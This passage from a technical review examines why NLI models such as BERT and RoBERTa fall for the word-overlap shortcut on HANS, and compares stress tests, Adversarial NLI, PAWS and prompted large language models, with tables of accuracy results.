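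Four of the nine heads mainly connect words that occur in both premise and hypothesis, which is the information the overlap shortcut relies on. Most of the others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the *heuristic core*. Removing them did not improve HANS accuracy, although it should have if they only served the shortcut. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four types of non-entailment pair.

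| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | Prepositional phrases | Clauses after "if" | Clauses after verbs such as "believed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
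| Three core heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps by 41 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing three heads lowered accuracy on swaps to 3.6%. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain the single-head result, since removing a typical head outside the core changed almost nothing. The heads in the core don't all have the same effect, however, since removing the one in layer 10 improved performance on both types of constituent pair.

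These results suggest that BERT keeps the shortcut and builds on it. To reject "The lawyer visited the doctors", a model has to match the words in the two sentences before it can detect that their roles have changed. The overlap heads do the matching, and heads added later in training appear to use those matches to compare the roles. This fits Joshi and colleagues' point that overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. It may also explain why, in Korakakis and colleagues' experiment, the product of experts improved BERT's HANS score and also made word overlap easier to recover from its representations.

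As Bhaskar and colleagues removed more components, HANS accuracy fell fairly smoothly. If a model gains these components one by one in training, its HANS accuracy should also rise gradually, without a sharp threshold.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT. They found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently. Five of the nine heads also belong to the core of a BERT model trained on the Quora pairs, so they may detect repeated words before any fine-tuning, though the researchers didn't test this. Shortcuts in other tasks also involve particular heads. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports that shortcut words in a text classifier's input can change which words attention heads attend to and how the heads' output affects the label.

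Nobody seems to have connected the heuristic core with Juneja and colleagues' clusters. Models in both clusters might share the core and differ in how much additional computation builds on it. Pruning a few models from each cluster could test this.

### Information that the classifier doesn't use

If good and bad runs share so much, the low-scoring ones might already encode the information needed for HANS and fail only at the final classification step. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delbari and Pilehvar, 2025) argues for this explanation. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and DistilBERT (a lighter version of BERT) on MNLI five times each. They then froze each model and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the HANS labels from the vector that the model's own classifier receives.

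| Model | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Balanced accuracy | Probe on HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 82.1 | 97.3 | 9.6 | 53.5 | 91.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.3 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.5 | 98.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 95.4 |

DistilBERT helps fill the gap in the curve between 80% and 84% on MNLI, and it is still close to the floor at 82%.

The probes did far better than the models' own classifiers. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels reached only about 56%, so memorisation can't explain the result. Delbari and Pilehvar compared two BERT runs that scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, and found that probes on them reached 95.5% and 95.0% respectively. They conclude that the network reliably encodes the relevant knowledge in every run, but the boundaries of the randomly initialised classifier differ between runs. Most HANS pairs fall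 within the region that the classifier labels "entailment", but the entailment and non-entailment pairs are still well separated.

The probe's accuracy on HANS also rose with more MNLI training data, as did accuracy on MNLI. If the probe measures knowledge of inference, models learn much of what HANS requires well before that knowledge changes their answers.

A probe's success on HANS may not show that the model represents entailment, because every HANS template has a single correct label and the probe could succeed by recognising the template. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't control for this. Delbari and Pilehvar point out that probing doesn't succeed on every dataset. For a BERT model trained on the Quora pairs, a probe reached only 61.4% on PAWS, against 57.2% with shuffled labels. But PAWS wasn't built from a few dozen templates with fixed labels, so template recognition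 could equally explain the difference between the two datasets. Training the probe on some HANS templates and testing it on the others would help to decide between the explanations. Delbari and Pilehvar also warn that linear separability may oversimplify what a model has learned.

Delbari and Pilehvar also question whether word overlap causes the errors. They balanced the three labels at every level of overlap, which left 235,000 MNLI pairs, and fine-tuned BERT on these. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on the entailment half fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, so overall accuracy dropped slightly. They argue that balancing should have improved the results if overlap were the main problem. It seems more likely that balancing removed the reason to answer "entailment" at full overlap, so the model did so less often, but added no counterexamples from which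 to learn a better rule.

Other recent studies support the idea that a model can encode information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on one task, a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the language model answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

How a model encodes knowledge also seems to matter. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers to familiar questions with arbitrary words, so that the answer for European places became "crab" and the answer for Asian places became "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven language models on some places and tested them on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could get Munich right only by using what it already knew about continents. Across 70 kinds of fact, a linear probe's accuracy before fine-tuning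 correlated with success on the new cases at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The probe's accuracy predicted that success better than whether the model could state the original facts.

For HANS, this suggests measuring how easily a linear probe can read subject and object roles from BERT before fine-tuning on MNLI, as well as testing whether BERT can use those roles to choose a verb form. The analogy is limited because Mehri and Schütze's training data contained no easy shortcut that competed with the knowledge they were testing.

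### Word overlap in larger models

Word overlap continues to shape the representations of much larger and newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparing their meanings. Each test item had three sentences: an original *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *d* that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A layer passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor:

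dist(*a*, *p*) < min(dist(*a*, *d*), dist(*p*, *d*))

Failures occurred at every depth, but they were most common around the middle layers and less common near the top. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped mainly in the later layers. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but they struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who does what to whom. HANS's subject-object swaps also test whether a model can tell who does what to whom.

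The effect can influence practical tools. BERTScore, which grades summaries using BERT-style representations, scored a misleading text containing many words from the source at least as high as the correct summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20% of cases.

These tests measure distances between representations, not whether a model answers inference questions correctly. A model can place two sentences close together because they share words and still classify the pair correctly in a later step. In Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT model, correct answers on subject-object swaps even depended on attention heads that detect shared words. So if word overlap strongly affects a larger model's representations, that is weak evidence that the model would fail on HANS.

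## Whether stress tests, Adversarial NLI and PAWS show the same pattern

The HANS curve starts flat because the word-overlap shortcut causes very few errors on MNLI but gives the wrong answer on half of HANS. Other challenge sets share these two properties only in part, so they help test this explanation. Accuracy should also start flat on a set where a shortcut that works on MNLI fails, but it should rise roughly linearly with MNLI accuracy on a set that only makes ordinary pairs somewhat harder.

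### How the stress tests work

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with the MNLI errors of one of the best models of the time. They sorted a sample of these by cause, and word overlap was the largest group, at 29%. They then wrote programs to generate test pairs for six weaknesses:

- Two competence tests check knowledge and reasoning. The antonymy test replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story. → I hate the Cinderella story", and the correct label is always contradiction. The numerical reasoning test changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". Reversing an entailed pair makes a neutral one, and changing only the number makes a contradiction.
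- Three distraction tests add words that don't affect the label. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length mismatch test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.
- One noise test puts a spelling error in the hypothesis.

Naik and colleagues tested six models without BERT-style pretraining. The models scored between 64% and 74% on MNLI, where random guessing among the three labels scores 33%. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on the matched versions of the stress tests. Numerical reasoning has only one version.

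| Test | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antonymy | 6.3 | 36.4 |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2 | 31.3 |
| Negation | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Length mismatch | 48.0 | 63.7 |
| Spelling errors | 51.1 | 68.3 |

Only the competence tests start near or below chance. In both, the two sentences share nearly all their words, and wrong answers of "entailment" made up most of the errors, at about 86% on antonymy and 78% of the numerical errors shared by the best and worst models. In most of the other shared numerical errors, the models labelled entailed pairs with "more than" or "less than" as contradictions. Naik and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers often used these phrases to write contradictions for MNLI. Treating the phrases as signs of contradiction could explain why scores fall below 33%, since the models also fail on some pairs that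 the overlap shortcut would get right.

Despite its name, the word overlap test works differently from HANS. Adding "and true is true" makes the hypothesis less similar to the premise, so models that use overlap as a sign of entailment tend to switch to "neutral". For one of the six models, false "neutral" answers made up 35% of errors on MNLI and 86% on this test. The negation test also produced more false "neutral" answers, rather than the false contradictions one would expect.

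### Which stress tests bend

Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on all six tests, so the curves are directly comparable. They trained the models on MNLI and SNLI together and averaged ten runs of each. ELMo is an early set of pretrained word representations, and XLNet is a pretrained model that comes in sizes similar to BERT's.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Numerical | Antonymy | Negation | Word overlap | Length | Spelling |
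| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | 77.4 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 74.2 | 69.3 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 79.8 | 50.1 | 21.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 58.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 72.4 | 49.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| XLNet-base | 86.8 | 66.3 | 40.3 | 75.7 | 57.2 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 80.3 |
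| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 | 72.5 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 63.4 | 85.1 | 82.0 |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 | 75.8 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 60.5 | 67.5 | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 60.0 | 63.1 | 87.7 | 85.7 |

Numerical reasoning most closely matches the HANS curve. Both versions of ESIM score 21%, and scores then rise above 60% as MNLI accuracy increases. The 2018 models all scored between 21% and 31%, which extends the flat part of the curve down to 64% on MNLI. From ESIM with ELMo to RoBERTa-large, the average gain per point of MNLI accuracy is 3.9 points on numerical reasoning, 2.5 on HANS, 2.4 on antonymy, 1.1 on length and spelling, 0.7 on negation and 0.5 on word overlap.

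Accuracy on antonymy seems to start rising earlier, although ESIM's 53% may be partly due to the SNLI training pairs, which the 2018 models didn't have. Models may also learn antonyms one word pair at a time. Naik and colleagues found that about 90% of the antonym pairs that their best and worst models on this test both got right occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both got wrong. Accuracy may also be close to its maximum, because human checkers agreed with the "contradiction" label for only 86% of a sample.

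Like HANS scores, scores on the numerical test become unstable once they start to rise. The standard deviation between runs is 1.0 point for ESIM, 3.8 for BERT-base and 5.3 for RoBERTa-large. By the calculation used earlier for HANS, BERT-base's score varies as much as it would on a test of about 60 independent pairs, although that test has 7,596 pairs. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on other numerical pairs instead of on MNLI raised BERT-base's score from 41% to 48%.

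The bend doesn't seem to appear on every test of reasoning about quantities. Zhou and colleagues also used 1,384 pairs about quantities from real texts such as news reports and Reddit posts. Accuracy on these rose from 56% for ESIM to 66% for RoBERTa-large, or 0.8 points per MNLI point, with no flat stretch at the start. Real texts probably yield fewer pairs in which nearly every word matches and only the numbers decide the label. If so, whether the bend appears depends at least as much on how the test is built as on the skill it is meant to measure.

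A flat curve also doesn't prove that models rely on a shortcut. On SICK, a set of pairs based on image and video descriptions, all eight models scored between 55% and 58%. Differences in labelling between SICK and the training data are one possible reason for the flat scores.

### What extra training does to the stress tests

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) tested whether fine-tuning ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model on a few examples from each stress test would fix their errors on it. A small number of word overlap or negation examples closed the gap between accuracy on those tests and accuracy on the original data. Spelling and length examples did not significantly improve accuracy on their tests. Numerical reasoning examples closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original data.

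A model can close the gap just by learning to ignore one phrase. When Naik and colleagues expanded the training data with a copy of every pair that had "and false is not true" added, a simple recurrent network's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%. It scored 49% when the added phrase was "green is not red".

More varied training data improved RoBERTa's numerical reasoning. The model scored 62.1% on the numerical reasoning test after training on SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and 80.6% after also training on Adversarial NLI, which has many examples involving numbers. Its MNLI accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, and its score on the word overlap test didn't improve.

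### Adversarial NLI

For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to find whatever a current model got wrong, rather than test a fixed list of weaknesses. A worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and then saw the model's probabilities. If the model chose the target label, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label.

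Nie and colleagues did this in three rounds, adding the data from each round to the training set for the next model.

| Round | Model to fool | Training data of that model | Passages | Verified model errors, share of all hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% |
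| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions | 8.6% |

The Adversarial NLI test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the human check, so the BERT-large model from round 1 scores 0% on its own round. Chance is 33%, since the three labels are equally common. In the later rounds, each attempt was made against one RoBERTa model chosen at random from a group, so a pair that fooled that model didn't necessarily fool the others. RoBERTa models trained on the same data as these groups scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3.

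A simple calculation shows why related models also fall below chance. Suppose a second model repeats the first model's wrong answer on a share *s* of the test pairs, and picks at random between the other two labels on the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − *s*) / 2

The Adversarial NLI test sets contain examples that a target model got wrong. With three labels, a second model that guesses at random repeats the target model's wrong answer a third of the time and scores 33%. If it repeats that answer 60% of the time and splits its other answers evenly between the remaining two labels, it scores 20%. This holds for any kind of mistake the two models share.

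The mistakes were varied. A linguist tagged 500 development pairs from each round, often with several tags per pair. On average, 58% required outside facts or reasoning, 27% involved numbers, 23% used wordplay, reordered sentences or similar tricks, and 22% depended on word meanings. The share with numbers fell from 38% in round 1 to 10% in round 3. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that this is because workers try many kinds of reasoning and settle on those that are hard for the current model, and a model trained on round 1 should be better with numbers. Each ANLI round targets the weaknesses of a particular model, unlike HANS, which tests every model for the same shortcut.

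ANLI scores therefore depend on how closely a model resembles the ones each round targeted. When trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on MNLI and BERT-large scored 86.7%. RoBERTa also did better on round 1, with 47.6% against 0%. Despite its higher MNLI score, it did worse than BERT-large on the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa models, with 25.4% against 28.9% on round 2 and 22.1% against 28.8% on round 3.

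### A V-shaped curve on ANLI

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, plotted the curve with many more points. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one training dataset and three OOD tests for each of five language tasks. They varied ID accuracy by changing the model's size and the number of training steps, training examples and parameters adjusted in training.

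As MNLI accuracy rose, ANLI accuracy first fell and then recovered, staying between about 28% and 38%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first get better at a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, and later learn to ignore it.

Accuracy on ANLI could also fall and then rise because of how its examples were selected. A model that has learned nothing should score about 33%. As it learns from MNLI, it starts to resemble the models that the crowdworkers had to fool, which were also trained on MNLI, and it makes more of the same mistakes. A stronger model then avoids some of them. Accuracy would therefore fall and then rise even if word overlap played no part. Checking whether the fall is concentrated in pairs with high word overlap would help to separate the two explanations.

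A result from another BOSS task fits the selection account. Yuan and colleagues tested toxic-comment classifiers on comments they had altered with automated attacks until a model misclassified them. Accuracy on these comments fell steadily as ordinary accuracy rose.

The closest match to HANS in BOSS comes from question answering. As models improved on SQuAD, they at first improved slowly on AdversarialQA, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool a model. After a turning point, small gains on SQuAD came with large gains on AdversarialQA. Yuan and colleagues call this a piecewise linear relation, meaning two straight segments with different slopes. For two of the strongest models, F1 rose from 93.1 to 94.4 on SQuAD and from 51.2 to 57.5 on AdversarialQA, a slope of about five. Although AdversarialQA was written to fool a model, as Adversarial NLI was, scores on it did not fall before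 rising. One difference is that F1 scores for extracted answers start near zero, so there is no chance level of 33% to fall below.

### ANLI scores since GPT-3

GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored close to chance on ANLI. Later models did better, but those with higher MNLI scores did not always have higher ANLI scores. The table combines results over all ANLI rounds from Nie and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. "Prompted" means that the model was given a few MNLI examples in its input and had no further training.

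| Model | Adaptation | MNLI | ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | Trained on SNLI and MNLI | 86.7 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa | Trained on SNLI and MNLI | 90.8 | 31.1 |
| T5-3B | Trained on MNLI | 90.6 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | Prompted | 39.8 | 33.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Prompted | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | Prompted | 71.2 | 50.9 |
| RoBERTa | Trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 91.0 | 53.7 |
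| XLNet | Trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 89.6 | 55.1 |

RoBERTa and T5-3B have almost the same MNLI accuracy but differ by 15 points on ANLI. Text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, scores 19 points lower than T5-3B on MNLI but five points higher on ANLI. Prompted models haven't adapted to MNLI's labelling conventions, which probably lowers their MNLI scores, so a single curve can't describe both prompted and fine-tuned models.

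Training on ANLI itself raises scores, but partly through clues in the wording of the hypotheses. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses, it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% when it also had the passages. A similar hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI stayed near chance on all three rounds, at 29% to 33%.

For models fine-tuned on ordinary datasets such as MNLI or SNLI, Gupta and colleagues found best scores of 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on rounds 1, 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. The gaps they report imply an ID accuracy of about 92%. Weighted by test set size, the three scores average 56%, ten points above T5-3B. This suggests a steep rise at the right-hand edge of the plot, but the scores cover only models up to 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters.

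Boglioni and colleagues reported 68.3% for OLMo2 32B in a December 2025 paper, but they removed all neutral pairs, which raises chance to 50%. The score covers 37% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 26% for text-davinci-003. This comparison is rough because neutral pairs may be harder than the rest. OLMo2 had learned the task from only 128 MNLI examples, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

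### PAWS

PAWS tests nearly the same shortcut as HANS on a different task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The shortcut is to say yes when the sentences contain the same words. PAWS builds its pairs by swapping words within a sentence or translating it into another language and back, and people then inspected the results. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

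Tu and colleagues trained models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and tested them on the 677 PAWS pairs based on Quora questions. Random guessing between the two labels scores 50%. A model that takes the shortcut of always answering "paraphrase" is right only on the pairs that are paraphrases, so it can score below 50%. The HANS column gives results for the same architectures trained on MNLI.

| Model | QQP | PAWS-QQP | HANS |
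| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 83.0 | 40.6 | 49.9 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 49.1 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 36.1 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.3 | 40.1 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 42.6 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0 | 39.5 | 77.1 |

The PAWS curve has a flat part but no clear rise. The best PAWS score is only two points higher than the score without pretraining, and standard deviations between runs are mostly one to two points. Pretraining raised BERT-base's score by 13 points on HANS but lowered it by more than four on PAWS.

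Tu and colleagues argue that the mechanism is the same but that PAWS requires more counterexamples. QQP has 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions contain exactly the same words, while MNLI has 727 comparable counterexamples by their count. PAWS sentences are also more complex. They average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and their parse trees average 11.4 levels in height, against 7.5.

Models trained on HANS pairs soon reach 100% accuracy. When Tu and colleagues trained models on the same number of PAWS pairs, 11,990, accuracy rose slowly and barely reached about 90% even with all of them.

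Comparing the learning curves doesn't isolate the effect of complex sentences, because a model can improve on HANS by learning its templates. Better evidence is that, within PAWS, the accuracy of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base falls as sentences get longer and their parse trees get taller.

If Tu and colleagues are right, the PAWS curve should eventually rise too. The best model that Gupta and colleagues trained on an ordinary paraphrase dataset scored 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, with an in-distribution accuracy of about 93%. That score is eight points above the best in the table, a larger gap than one would expect from chance on 677 pairs. This could be where accuracy starts to rise, but one model is not enough to establish that the curve bends.

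### Whether success on one set carries over to another

Averaging several tests can hide a bend in the accuracy curve. *GLUE-X* tests models trained on MNLI on SNLI, SICK and MNLI's mismatched genres. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, MNLI accuracy rises from 83.6% to 89.5% and the out-of-distribution average rises from 70.9% to 77.3%. That is about 1.1 points per MNLI point, much slower than the rise in HANS accuracy over the same range.

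GLUE-X includes HANS, but it tests models trained on RTE and averages their HANS results with those on SciTail, a set based on science exam questions. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, RTE accuracy rises by 17.7 points and this average by 18.3. That looks like an ordinary trend with a slope close to 1, but the average could hide a different pattern on HANS alone.

Boglioni and colleagues kept their eight NLI sets separate. If one general ability to resist shortcuts explained success on HANS, ANLI and PAWS, the partial correlations between these tests, controlling for ID accuracy, should be positive in every model. But their signs varied from model to model, as the previous section described.

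The results are uneven, as the accuracies of the largest model in each family show. Both models learned from 128 MNLI examples, and chance accuracy is 50% throughout. WNLI tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (ID) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
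| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OLMo2 is 15 points ahead on ANLI and 18 on PAWS, but only two on HANS, and it is 21 points behind on SciTail. The averages come from only three runs, and OLMo2's MNLI accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the small differences are weak evidence. The large differences on ANLI and PAWS are harder to attribute to chance.

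The partial correlations describe changes within a fine-tuning run, so they don't rule out a link across models with different pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' averages weakly suggest one. BERT-large and XLNet-base score almost the same on MNLI, but BERT-large scores six points higher on HANS and nine points higher on numerical reasoning, the two tests with the most similar curves. However, XLNet-base scores three points higher on antonymy.

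## How large language models do on HANS

Nearly all the models discussed so far learned NLI by fine-tuning. Later language models can also label sentence pairs from an instruction alone. Some of them score well above chance (50%) on HANS, while every fine-tuned model on the original curve with similar MNLI accuracy scored at chance.

### Three meanings of MNLI accuracy

When a model is fine-tuned on all of MNLI, its MNLI accuracy measures how much it learned from 393,000 labelled pairs, including shortcuts. When a model is tuned on a small sample, as with the OPT and OLMo2 models that saw 128 examples, its accuracy depends much more on what it already knew. For a prompted model, MNLI is one more test rather than in-distribution data, and the score depends heavily on how the researchers phrase the question.

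In 2025, Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, whether each hypothesis followed, and it scored 91% on MNLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked it to choose among the three labels in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), it scored 81.5%. The gap between these scores is almost as wide as the whole rising segment. Grok 4.7, a 2026 model that reasons before answering, scored 71.8% on 400 MNLI pairs, about the same as the Decomposable Attention model in 2019. But Grok 4.7 correctly labelled 98% of newly written pairs in MNLI's style.

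Disputed labels probably explain much of that difference, because volunteers had confirmed the intended labels of the new pairs. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues looked at 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

### Fine-tuned language models

Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 391,722 MNLI pairs, then on up to 73,080 more that were either taken from MNLI or generated by a second Llama-2-7B. They expected the synthetic pairs to strengthen the shortcut, so that HANS accuracy would fall while MNLI accuracy rose. This happened only in the model first trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. HANS accuracy also dropped in the model trained on the full dataset, but unevenly. In most settings, extra MNLI data helped HANS accuracy more than synthetic data did, or hurt it less.

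Their counts suggest why the effect was small. Of the MNLI pairs with full word overlap, 2,139 are entailments and 241 are not, so the shortcut is right 90% of the time. In the synthetic data the figures are 24,360 and 2,194, or 92%. The generator produced overlapping pairs more than twice as often as MNLI's crowdworkers did, but the share of those pairs that were counterexamples was almost the same.

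Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased training set in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on the non-entailment lexical overlap pairs towards zero. This was a more extreme change to the training data than Tu and colleagues' removal of counterexamples, but it had the same result in a model about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors* supplies separate scores for the two halves. Its researchers tuned two models on a small part of MNLI in three ways. The first was ordinary tuning, and the second put a sentence describing the right approach before each example. The third also used a sentence describing a tempting wrong approach, and minimised

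*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, *L*₊ the loss when the input includes the good advice, and *L*₋ the loss when it includes the bad advice. The minus sign rewards the model for doing worse under bad advice. The scores in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* are:

| Model | Tuning | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
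| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| | Good advice | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| | Good and bad advice | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| | Good advice | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| | Good and bad advice | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

With ordinary tuning, both models beat RoBERTa-large on MNLI by about two points but trail it on HANS by roughly ten, with balanced accuracies of 70% and 72%. Two features of the training could account for this. The researchers used a small sample of MNLI, and by McCoy and colleagues' count, a random tenth of MNLI has only about 26 counterexamples. They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Adapters, which work similarly, lowered RoBERTa's HANS scores at a given MNLI accuracy.

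### Prompted models

The first very large models needed examples in the prompt to do well on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% with no examples, rising to 60.0% and then 73.2% as the researchers added examples. GPT-2 stayed near 50% even with examples. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction tuning also did poorly with no examples and much better with one, but gained little after three or four.

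*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) gives the most detailed results for the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS separately. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, who were not connected with the BOSS benchmark, built a Shortcut Suite that includes 3,000 pairs for each HANS heuristic and 3,000 MNLI pairs. They prompted models in three ways, asking for a label directly, giving three MNLI examples first, or asking for step-by-step analysis before the label. Each HANS cell below gives accuracy on the entailment half, then the non-entailment half, averaged over the three heuristics.

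| Model | MNLI, direct | HANS, direct | HANS, three MNLI examples | HANS, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 / 82.0 | 76.6 / 63.5 | 77.1 / 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 65.2 / 60.8 | 93.8 / 23.8 | 73.1 / 57.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 68.8 / 43.1 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 72.0 / 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2 | 83.9 / 59.2 | | 58.6 / 80.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5 | 92.6 / 49.3 | | 73.9 / 76.3 |
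| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 82.6 / 64.5 | 95.0 / 53.4 | 69.6 / 69.9 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 / 84.5 | 94.0 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 85.1 |

Prompted large language models don't show the flat segment. Mistral-7B, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 68% on HANS despite scoring only 49% on MNLI. This fits the explanation that fine-tuned models learn the strict shortcut from MNLI, since a model that never trained on MNLI's labels is less likely to learn it. Prompted models still lean towards "entailment" in most cases, but seldom as completely as fine-tuned models do.

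A few examples can restore the old pattern. With three random MNLI pairs in its prompt, Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" to nearly everything on HANS, although its MNLI accuracy barely changed. BERT did much the same after training on 32 pairs. The examples may have made "entailment" a more likely answer in general. Their source also matters. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples from the shortcut sets instead, it scored about 83% and 61% on the two halves of HANS, better than with no examples.

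GPT-4's balanced accuracy on HANS was about 90% when it answered directly. It rejected every false hypothesis in the lexical overlap group, where Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT-base rejected 9.5%. GPT-4 rejected only 73.5% in the subsequence group and 80.0% in the constituent group. T5-11B also did much better on lexical overlap than on the other two groups.

The prompt can change these scores a lot. GPT-3.5's balanced accuracy is 63% in the table, while Min and colleagues cite 75% from another study. They measured 82% for GPT-4o, with or without five examples, lower than the older GPT-4's score in the table.

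By their counts, adding meaning graphs to GPT-4o's input produced 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS. It also produced about 1,500 more correct answers. If *x* of the added "no" answers were right and *y* wrong, then *x* + *y* = 1,759 and *x* − *y* ≈ 1,500, which gives about 1,630 right and 130 wrong. On MNLI, the same calculation gives roughly 350 right and 1,920 wrong. The graphs therefore did more than make GPT-4o say "no" at random. They exaggerated small differences that decide the label in HANS but usually not in MNLI.

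### Does written reasoning help?

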